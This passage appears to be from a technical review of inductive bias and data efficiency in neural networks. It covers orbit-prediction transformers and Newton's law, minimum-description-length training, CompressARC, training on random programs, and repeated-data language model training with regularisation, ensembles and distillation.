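The addition networks could be tested on every sum left out of training, so perfect accuracy was strong evidence that they had learned the rule. Few datasets allow such a complete test. On the rest, a network may predict well by using a patchwork of local rules instead of the law that produced the data. Researchers tell the two apart by generating data from a known law, training a network on it and then looking for the law in the network.

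### Planetary orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion because astronomers could predict it before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains how other bodies move. Between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r, the force is

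F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where G is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens for 25 epochs. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

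To find out what the network had learned besides positions, Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalised from a little new data, a method they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine all later motion. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should treat two orbits alike when the quantities are alike. They made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different orbital states and different outputs for similar ones.

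They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to express its predictions in terms of m₁, m₂ and r. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they replaced the network with a simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

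That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit and so can't be inferred from its positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. That experiment produced the formula F ∝ m₁/e^r, so missing information explains at most part of the failure.

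The training data also gave Newton's law no advantage over Kepler's ellipses. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and found each position by solving Kepler's equation, which locates a planet on its ellipse at a given time. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry perfectly, but nothing about force, would already have the lowest possible loss. More training on the same orbits could therefore have favoured Newton's law only through an inductive bias.

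The same study found a similar ambiguity in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves predicted a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so a model can predict legal moves without telling the two boards apart.

### Three changes that produce Kepler or Newton

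Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure on orbits to three missing inductive biases and added each in turn.

The first is spatial smoothness. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, which starts out random, so nothing tells the network at first that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear formula for recovering the coordinates from these lists explained only 86% of their variation. Points on a circular orbit blurred into four clouds, and a network without accurate positions can't compute r reliably. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the unexplained share of the variation was about

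0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V bins and D training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore take about 14 times as much data to reach an equally good map. Using the coordinates themselves instead of tokens makes the map unnecessary.

But with continuous coordinates, small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Liu and colleagues introduced their second bias, stability, by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that tokens worked better.

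These two changes produced Kepler's solution. With 100 past positions as input, the network's internal activity encoded the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). The third change, temporal locality, limited the input to the last two positions. R² then rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

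The equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2·x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing the last term. Liu and colleagues present locality as a general assumption about nature, but they chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two positions. Two positions are enough only because every orbit in their data has the same central mass. In the earlier study, that mass varied.

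The Newtonian network also predicted less accurately than the Keplerian one. Longer contexts gave lower errors because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out noise, so selecting by validation loss would have favored the Keplerian network. In this experiment, the more fundamental law appeared only when researchers restricted the context length, which made the predictions worse.

The evidence for a Newtonian network here is also weaker than the evidence against one in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which show that a quantity can be read from a network's activity. Vafa and colleagues had avoided such probes because they can't show which of several readable quantities the network uses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

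### When the training objective rejects an exact solution

In the orbits example, two explanations had the same loss. On a small sample, a wrong explanation can even have a lower loss than the right one. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla, Roni Katzir and colleagues have studied this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

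Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched for networks that gave the shortest combined description of the network and the data. They found small networks for several formal languages and proved that these were correct for inputs of any length. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, showed for one simple language that the correct network is an optimum of the description-length objective but not of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on the size of the weights, early stopping or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

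In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six languages, including nested brackets, sums and a tiny fragment of English. For each language, they started from an exact network, one that gives every possible next symbol its true probability, and tested whether further optimisation kept it.

For aⁿbⁿ, the exact network takes 139 bits to state and encodes 500 training strings in 1,532 bits. A search that minimised only the training loss, with a cap on network size, moved to a network that takes 430 bits to state and encodes the same strings in 1,488. This second network has a lower training loss, but its loss on a nearly complete set of test strings is 13% above the optimum. The exact network has a much shorter total description length, because the second saves 44 bits on the data but takes 291 more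 to state.

A standard result in statistics explains why such drift is normal. Suppose a network already has the true value of some probability. The frequencies in a finite sample differ from the true ones by chance, so adjusting the value to fit the sample shortens the encoded data by about 0.72 bits on average. But stating a value as precisely as 500 observations justify takes about ½·log₂(500) = 4.5 bits. Every such adjustment therefore lowers the training loss, even though most of them increase the total description length.

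Penalties on weight size, such as weight decay, don't fix this, because a small weight can still need a long description. Abudy and colleagues write weights as fractions, so 1/10 has a short description and the smaller 1,117/50,000 has a long one. Weight penalties can also damage an exact solution. For example, a network can count with a unit that multiplies its previous value by exactly 1 at each step and adds 1 for each new symbol. If a penalty shrinks the multiplier to 0.99, a symbol seen 100 steps ago counts for only about 0.37. A penalty on description length doesn't push the multiplier away from 1, because 1 has one of the shortest descriptions.

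In an evolutionary search on the fragment of English, the final test loss was 39% above the optimum without a penalty, 21% with a penalty on squared weights, 13% with one on absolute weights and 2% with description length. When Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from exact networks for three of the simpler languages, it also moved away from those networks, but the test loss ended at most 5% above the optimum. They used only one penalty strength in that experiment. Kim and colleagues gained a lot on web text by tuning weight decay, so the experiment is a weak test of that method.

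Minimizing description length also doesn't always select the exact law. For strings of two kinds of matched brackets, the search replaced a 579-bit exact network with a 327-bit approximation that needed only nine more bits to encode the training data. Another search, which could change only the weights, found a 490-bit exact network, but on 500 strings the approximation still has the shorter total description. The 490-bit network would need several thousand distinct strings for its better predictions to offset its extra 163 bits.

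The main practical difficulty is that gradient descent can't minimise this kind of description length. A weight of 0.1 is written as 1/10, but 0.1001 is written as 1,001/10,000, so a tiny change in a weight can make its description much longer. The number of units also changes only in whole steps. The gradient therefore doesn't show which way to move. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks with better scores. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to two days to search for networks that could be described in a few hundred bits. They also put the exact network into the starting population and let the search use the special functions that this network needed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the objective favours exact or nearly exact networks, but much weaker evidence that a search would find them unaided.

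### Compressing one puzzle by gradient descent

A description length can be made smooth by specifying numbers only approximately. Suppose the sender and receiver of a message share a source of random numbers with mean 0 and spread 1. To convey a number with mean μ and spread σ instead takes about

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

For a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.1, that is 3.3 bits. Reducing the spread to 0.01 raises it to 6.6 bits. The number of bits changes gradually with μ and σ, so gradient descent can reduce it.

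Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used this method in CompressARC, a system for ARC-AGI-1 benchmark puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. CompressARC trains a separate, randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle alone. The network turns a set of approximately specified numbers into colour probabilities for every cell. The loss is the number of bits needed to specify these numbers plus the number needed to correct the network's output for the known grids. The missing answer adds nothing to the loss, so the network fills it in based on its compressed description of the known grids.

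CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. It trained for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, and accuracy rose with more steps on the same few grids. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report. A standard image network trained separately on each of the same puzzles solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% in 2024 on a different set of the benchmark's puzzles.

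In one case, Liao and Gu could read the rule from the compressed description. The puzzle required colouring boxes according to which side of the grid they were on. Of the 18 tables of numbers that CompressARC can use as input, 14 ended up with no information. The other four held, among other things, the positions of the dividing lines and the colour matched with each direction. In some repeat runs, one of these four also lost its information, and the network then usually failed.

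Much of the inductive bias came from the architecture, which Liao and Gu describe as heavily engineered. They built the network so that swapping colours, reordering the examples, or rotating or flipping the grids changes its output in the same way. They also added layers for particular operations, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the benchmark's training puzzles to guide the design. The system's failures reflect these choices, since it can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

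The loss in their algorithm also has no term for the network's weights. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, more than it takes to write out many puzzles cell by cell. Something other than the loss must therefore keep the weights from memorising the grids, and the built-in symmetries are a likely candidate. The image network that scored 0.75% lacked both the compression objective and the special architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

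### Training on random programs

Researchers can also supply a simplicity bias through the training data. Programs made of random bits follow Solomonoff's weighting, in which shorter programs are more likely. A network that learns to predict the output of these programs should therefore learn to expect patterns with short explanations.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of random programs. They proved that, with unlimited data of this kind, the predictor with the lowest loss is a version of Solomonoff's predictor that limits program length and running time. A network can reach this predictor only if it can represent it and training finds it, assumptions that they call unrealistic. In the experiments, they ran random programs in a seven-instruction language for 1,000 steps each and kept up to 256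 symbols of output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences.

Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory suggests. Transformers trained on these outputs did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But when Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers directly on those tasks with sequences of 256 symbols, accuracy dropped on sequences of 1,024. These transformers had therefore not learned the underlying procedures in a form that works at any length.

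This method still requires someone to choose a programming language, and with it a notion of simplicity. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the probabilities of the instructions and obtained 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that, under mild conditions, such changes leave the predictor universal. They also point out that human text, unlike random programs, favours the tasks people care about, and propose mixing the two.

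Later work examines how closely such a network could approach the ideal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that the best way to learn from random programs is to spread belief over many possible universal computers as well as over programs, but this is uncomputable, like Solomonoff's original method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how robust predictors learned in this way are.

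Random programs are attractive when the human dataset is fixed because producing them takes only computation. They contain no facts about the world, but they could give a network a better inductive bias before it trains on the human text. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this on synthetic tasks, not human writing.

### From known laws to human text

In the orbit and puzzle experiments, researchers used their knowledge of the answer to supply the missing bias. They chose two positions because Newton's law needs two, and colour symmetry because the puzzles have it. Minimising description length and training on random programs are more general approaches, but so far the first requires a compute-intensive search even for tiny networks, and the second has given only small gains on new tasks.

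These experiments also depend on knowing the law behind the data. Abudy and colleagues could say that a network was 2% above the optimum because they had written the grammar themselves. For human text, nobody knows the optimum or has an exact network to start from. Text also contains so many isolated facts that a collection of special cases may be the correct description of part of it.

In other respects, text may favour general laws more than the orbit data do. The orbit data involved only one kind of problem, and ellipses were enough to solve it perfectly. A library also describes tides, pendulums and cannonballs, and one law of motion could shorten the description of all of them. The description would include that law only once, whereas separate rules for each subject would each add to its length. The orbit experiments can't show whether gradient descent would exploit this saving.

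Text also contains the laws themselves. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given the positions of a planet in each of five simulated solar systems, with ten force values per system, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them, although the law had certainly appeared many times in the models' training text. The test is too small to show much about language models in general, but it shows that a model can fail to apply a law from its training text to unlabelled data. Testing whether a model could find a law that its training text doesn't state would require text written before anyone had discovered the law.

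## Language models trained many times on the same text

Vafa and colleagues could look for Newton's law inside a model because the law was already known. Nobody knows the law behind web text, so researchers can instead train language models on a fixed pool of text with more and more computation and measure how far the validation loss falls. Muennighoff and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes.

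### What another pass adds and what it costs

Four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much new text, according to the formula for effective data in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models". For a dataset of a billion tokens, the data term fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a predicted loss less than 0.02 nats higher than for four billion tokens of new text. The sixteenth pass adds 38% as much effective data as a pass over new text, and the forty-first adds only 7%.

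As Kim and colleagues point out, Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs that overfitted when they fitted this formula. Lovelace and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, modelled the rise in loss instead. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They then compared each result with the loss that Hoffmann's formula would predict if every repeated token were new. The gap between the two is the damage from repetition, and it was larger for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest version of their law is

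L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes and P the only new constant. Each extra pass lowers the third term by less than the pass before it, but always adds the same amount, P·N/U, to the fourth. Eventually a pass costs more than it gains. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of passes:

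1 + R = (b·B·U^(1−b) / (P·N))^(1/(1+b))

With b = 0.28, a model ten times larger should be trained for about a sixth as many passes. Min's results on a billion tokens roughly agree, with 112 passes best for a model with 153 million parameters and 20 for one with 1.5 billion. Even this simple law fits the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula does. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted versions with more constants, in which the damage grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats.

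To test the new law, they used it and two other formulas to divide a computation budget between model size and passes over 500 million tokens of text. They trained the models chosen with each formula, then doubled the budget and did the same again. Hoffmann's formula, which treats repeats as new text, gave ten passes at the higher budget, and the loss rose from 2.94 to 3.02. With the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, it rose from 2.93 to 2.96. The new law gave a much larger model and only three passes, and the loss fell from 2.92 to 2.88.

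### Stronger regularisation for a single model

The constant P depends on the training method as well as the text. Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced P by 70%. By the formula above, that reduction multiplies the best number of passes by about 2.6.

In September 2025, Kim and colleagues showed how much regularisation matters when compute is unlimited. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of filtered web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size, but a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss they could get with this setup was 3.75.

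They then tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay until no small change improved the model. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. At the largest models' peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks every weight by 0.32% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient from the loss halves in about 220 steps. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, halving would take about 6,900 steps.

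With these settings, the loss closely followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for single-pass training, so under this recipe the loss approaches its floor much faster as the model grows. Kim and colleagues fitted three constants to only four model sizes, but the largest model was already within about 0.04 nats of the floor, and changing the random seed moved the floor by at most 0.02.

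They chose a small batch size based on single-pass runs, kept it fixed, and showed the model the same sequences in the same order on every pass. In October 2026, Min showed that both choices matter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a billion tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Public recipes for models of similar size use batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences. The model's loss was only 0.012 nats lower than that of a model a third of its size when both used a batch of 512, but 0.116 nats lower at 64, so the larger batch removed most of the benefit of a larger model.

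Reducing the batch size further, to 16, eventually gave a lower training loss but a higher validation loss. Min found that small batches also partly replace weight decay. At a batch size of 64, the weight decay that was best after one pass was still best when the validation loss stopped falling. With large batches, tuning the weight decay was important.

The order of the text matters because a training sequence has a fixed length and usually contains pieces of several documents. At a batch size of 64, repeating the same sequences in the same order gave a loss of 3.011, and reshuffling them on each pass lowered it to 2.977. Repacking, which shuffles the documents and cuts new sequences from them on each pass, gave 2.971 after 24 passes. At a batch size of 512, repacking helped more, lowering the loss from 3.124 to 3.064.

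Min's last change was to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The original recipe exempted them from weight decay and used separate sets for reading and predicting tokens. Applying weight decay to a single shared set lowered the loss to 2.946 and moved the best stopping point to 32 passes. Sharing one set without weight decay had almost no effect. Min also tried to reproduce the benefit of small batches in large ones, for example by adding noise to the gradients, but found no consistent gain.

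*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026) adds noise to the input instead. Its method, masked-input regularisation, computes the usual loss on each batch and adds a second loss for the same text with a random share of tokens blanked out. A model may recall a memorised continuation by recognising one exact passage, perhaps from a rare name. Blanking tokens makes these clues unreliable, so the model has to rely more on patterns that many passages share. When added to strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five random seeds. The gain was only 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model, which has less capacity to memorise. Gains were similar on a dataset of mostly program code.

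*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* also replaces the sum in Hoffmann's formula with a law called SoftQ, in which model size and dataset size interact. In the paper's experiments, cutting a dataset from 400 million tokens to 100 million raised the loss more for larger models, whereas under the sum the increase would be the same for every model. Lovelace and colleagues found the same kind of interaction but expressed it with a different formula, which uses the ratio N/U.

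### Several small models instead of one large one

Kim and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the logits of 300-million-parameter models, each trained with its own random starting weights and data order. A single model had a loss of 3.57. As they added models, the loss fell toward a floor of 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. According to their fitted curves, two 300-million-parameter models together reach a loss of about 3.46, while one 600-million-parameter model reaches about 3.51. The members can't be too small, though. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a higher loss floor than a single model of unlimited size.

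The effect of averaging logits can be calculated exactly. For each possible next token, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the members give it, and let Z be the sum of these means over all tokens. Then, at each position,

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − ln(1/Z)

If the members agree completely, Z is 1 and the ensemble gains nothing, but any disagreement makes Z less than 1. Suppose two models both give the right token a probability of 0.5. One gives two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and their sum, Z, is 0.9. Dividing by Z raises the probability of the right token to 0.56, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The ensemble does better than either model because averaging partly cancels their different mistakes.

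An ensemble works best when its members are trained differently from the best single model. Kim and colleagues found that each member should make about twice as many passes over the data, with half the weight decay. The members then overfit more, but the lowest loss the ensemble can reach falls from 3.34 to 3.27.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li have a theory that may explain why several models can beat one large model. It concerns data with "multi-view" structure, in which several features can each give the right answer. Suppose a model has to predict whether the next pronoun is "he" or "she", and can use either the person's first name or an earlier pronoun. Say 80% of passages contain both clues, 10% only the name and 10% only the pronoun. A network that happens to learn the name first gets 90% of the passages right. Those passages then produce almost no gradient that would teach it the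 second clue, and it can memorise the rest. On new text it fails wherever the name is missing. A larger network has the same problem, because it too has little left to push it to learn the second clue once it has learned the first.

Separately trained networks may learn different clues. If each network picks one of two clues at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is one half for two networks, one in eight for four and one in 128 for eight. The theory also explains why more overfitted members make a better ensemble, if the extra training leads them to learn different clues.

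But the ensemble results don't confirm the theory for text. Any disagreement between the models lowers the ensemble's loss, even if it comes from random error, and averaging independent errors also gives gains that shrink as 1/K. The theory also requires clues that are about equally easy to learn. In the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, one clue was much simpler than the other, and ensembles did not reliably help.

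Kim and colleagues combined larger models with larger ensembles. They trained up to five models at each of four sizes, estimated the loss an unlimited ensemble would reach at each size, and then extrapolated those four estimates to unlimited model size. The extrapolated loss was 3.17, compared with 3.43 for a single regularised model and 3.75 for the standard recipe.

To convert this gain into an amount of text, they tuned the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. According to the curve, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17, or about a billion tokens. The data curves of all the recipes had nearly the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, and nearly the same limit with unlimited data, 1.89 to 1.96. Taking 0.235 and 1.9 as typical values gives

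((3.75 − 1.9) / (3.17 − 1.9))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.0

which is close to their figure. The small exponent means that reducing the excess loss by less than a third is equivalent to having five times the text. If the exponents and limits really are equal, the multiple is the same for datasets of any size.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation per prediction as a single model. Kim and colleagues avoided this extra computation by distillation. They trained an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32. They then generated text from the ensemble without a prompt and trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of the generated and original text. This student model had a loss of 3.36. The best model of that size trained without distillation had a loss of 3.57, so distillation kept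 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The student, with 300 million parameters, reaches a loss of 3.36, which is also below the limit of 3.43 for a directly trained model of unlimited size. Direct training had stopped at a worse network of the student's size, even after a careful search for the best settings. In this case, gradient-based search missed a better network that could be found without additional human text.

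Some of this gain is possible without an ensemble. In self-distillation, a single 300-million-parameter model generates text, and a new model of the same size and architecture trains on a mixture of that text and the original. The student's loss was about 3.43, far below its teacher's. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the student also trains on the original text. Kim and colleagues stress that the mixture is important, since other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret self-distillation as a hidden form of ensembling, in which the student learns the teacher's features as well as those it finds from its own random initialization.

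### The Slowrun contest

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) describes a contest in which all participants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest validation loss wins. The main track has almost no limit on computation. Q Labs, a research group, started the contest in February 2026 with a 2.7-billion-parameter model that used strong weight decay and reached a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes on eight H100 processors. Without strong regularisation, a model of that size had done worse than one half as large, which is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues.

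Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. Participants then improved the architecture, trained each model partly to imitate the previous one, and ran the text several times through some of the middle layers, which adds computation without adding parameters. By 23 April the record loss was 3.001. The run that set it took 68 hours on 32 processors, about 350 times the processor time of the first entry.

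Another track allows only one hour on eight processors. In two months, its participants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, about half the gain of the unlimited track, with only a quarter more training time than the first entry. So much of the progress came from better methods, with little added computation. Some of these methods match Min's findings on a different dataset. Shuffling the sequences on every pass lowered the loss by 0.026 nats, and a later switch to shuffling whole documents lowered it by another 0.007.

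*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for large ensembles by saving many models from the same training run. Training is divided into cycles of two passes over the text. In each cycle, the learning rate starts high, which moves the weights to a new region, and then falls so that they can settle. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls. *q0* saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, it trains the model both to predict the text and to match the probabilities of the last saved copy. When training ends, it fits an averaging weight for each copy on about 132,000 held-out tokens and takes the weighted average of the copies' predictions.

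Two runs of 128 passes each gave 128 copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, with a combined loss of 3.003. Eight independently trained models reached 3.048 with the same total of 256 passes. The new method matched that loss after about 56 passes. Without imitation of earlier copies, its loss at 256 passes was 3.028. Increasing the total from 256 to 960 passes lowered the full method's loss by only 0.016 nats, to 2.987.

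When Mandal and colleagues limited the average to eight copies, the fitted average included only two of the eight copies that performed best individually. The other copies chosen made up for each other's errors, which is where an ensemble's gain comes from. Mandal and colleagues present the method as inspired by Solomonoff induction, since both average over many explanations of the same data. The similarity is loose, because a few hundred copies from two to five training runs are a tiny and related group of explanations, and their weights depend on accuracy on held-out text, not on program length.

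### What the data-efficiency figures compare

In March 2026, Q Labs announced tenfold data efficiency for an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. Mandal and colleagues later reported 12.9-fold efficiency. Each group compared its method with a different baseline, so these figures are not directly comparable with each other or with the 5.17-fold efficiency of Kim and colleagues.

| Result | Unique tokens | Baseline | Multiple |
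|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, best single model | 200 million | Repeated-data recipe with tuned passes and size, usual weight decay | 2.09 |
| Kim and colleagues, ensemble of five models | 200 million | The same | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated joint floor | 200 million | The same | 5.17 |
| *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, masked inputs | 200 to 400 million | Recipe that already has strong weight decay | about 1.3 |
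| Mandal and colleagues, eight independent models | 100 million | Nanochat reference models | about 10 |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 100 million | Nanochat reference models | about 12.9 |

Kim and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that already gets the most out of repeated passes at the usual weight decay. Mandal and colleagues use nanochat, a small open training program, as their baseline and take the best result of three model sizes for each amount of text. They don't state how many passes the nanochat models made. With 100 million tokens, nanochat's loss is 4.73. Mandal and colleagues' own 1.8-billion-parameter model has a loss of 3.80 after one ordinary pass over the same amount of text. The nanochat curve reaches that loss at about 230 million tokens, or 2.3 times the data. After four ordinary passes, the model's loss is 3.365, which corresponds to 4 times the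 data.

Most of the 12.9 therefore came from earlier steps. The ensemble of eight independent models had already reached about 10, and the new method with more passes raised that by a factor of 1.3. Mandal and colleagues call the 12.9 cumulative. On the nanochat curve, the step from four ordinary passes to the final result is a factor of 3.2. This rough comparison puts the result much closer to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues obtained from an actual ensemble.

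The shape of the reference curve also affects the multiple. Between 100 and 200 million tokens, a drop of 0.1 nats on the nanochat curve corresponds to about 12 million more tokens, which adds 0.12 to the multiple. Between 1 and 1.6 billion tokens, the same drop corresponds to 600 million more and adds 6. So the multiple can rise quickly late in a series of improvements, even if each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

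Kim and colleagues report a still larger figure, 17.5, for continued training on mathematics. They trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection, with the settings of an earlier study, averaged 39.2%. About half of the improvement over a default run on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and several passes over the text, neither of which the 73-billion-token run used. Some of the 17.5 therefore reflects better settings rather than more learning from the same text. Stronger weight decay did not help here.

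### From small datasets to useful models

All the models trained from scratch in these studies used small pools of text. The largest pool was 6 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Kim and colleagues predict that the data-efficiency multiple stays constant, but they base this on four datasets covering an eightfold range, and a trillion tokens is about 600 times the size of the largest of the four.

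It isn't clear which way the result would change with more text. Overfitting depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so it may persist if models grow as well. But the gains from strong regularisation came at very high ratios. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters per unique token, which would mean seven trillion parameters for a trillion tokens. At the more usual ratio of one parameter to 20 tokens, there is much less overfitting for regularisation to prevent.

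The floors are less certain than the measured losses. Every point in the final fit for the 3.17 floor is an extrapolation from at most five ensemble sizes. Kim and colleagues say that such repeated extrapolation may be unreliable, so they also give the multiples for models they trained. An error of 0.02 nats in the floor would change the 5.17 estimate by about 7%, and assuming a different curve shape would change it too. Min's results suggest that a different data order would have lowered the losses Kim and colleagues extrapolated from. A recipe's floor may also lie well above the lowest loss the data allow.

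Validation loss is a good measure of how well a model predicts text but measures its usefulness only indirectly, so Kim and colleagues also tested their models on three benchmarks of school science and everyday physical knowledge. They chose their best recipe before looking at any benchmark results, so they couldn't have picked it for its scores. Models with lower validation loss generally scored better. Their best ensemble beat the best model without strong regularisation by 9% on average, and the best distilled model beat an unregularised model of the same size by about 7%.

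The smaller differences in loss between recent methods are harder to see in such tests. On the same three benchmarks, the 960-pass ensemble of Mandal and colleagues scored 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher than the eight independent models, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points. On one benchmark, it scored slightly lower than their 256-pass ensemble, although its validation loss was better. Masked inputs improved six of eight benchmark measures in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, with a gain of 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

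The same paper examined which tokens the model predicted better after training with masked inputs. The loss fell by at least one nat on 6.6% of validation tokens and rose by at least one nat on 5.4%, so the small average gain was the net result of many improvements and many deteriorations. The largest improvements were mostly in the middle of words or phrases, often after rare names, foreign-language text or messy web formatting. The correct token there was often an ordinary one, such as "and" or a comma. Unusual contexts now caused fewer prediction errors, which is a real improvement but isn't evidence that the model had learned a deeper explanation of the text's content.

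## Other training objectives and text rewritten from the same data

Masked-input regularisation blanks out part of the context but still trains a model to predict the next token. Masked diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. For each training sequence, the program picks a random masking rate between 0 and 1 and blanks each token with that probability. The model then predicts every blanked token from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts from a blank sequence and fills it in over several steps, much as image diffusion models turn noise into a picture.

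### Many exercises from one sentence

Suppose each word of "The cat sat down" is one token. Next-token training gets four prediction tasks from the sentence, because it predicts each word from the words before it, and a second pass repeats the same four. Masking lets the model predict each word from any selection of the other three. Each word has eight such selections, so the sentence yields 32 tasks. In general, a sequence of L tokens yields L tasks in next-token training and L·2^(L−1) with masking, so no training run could get through all the tasks in a single page of text.

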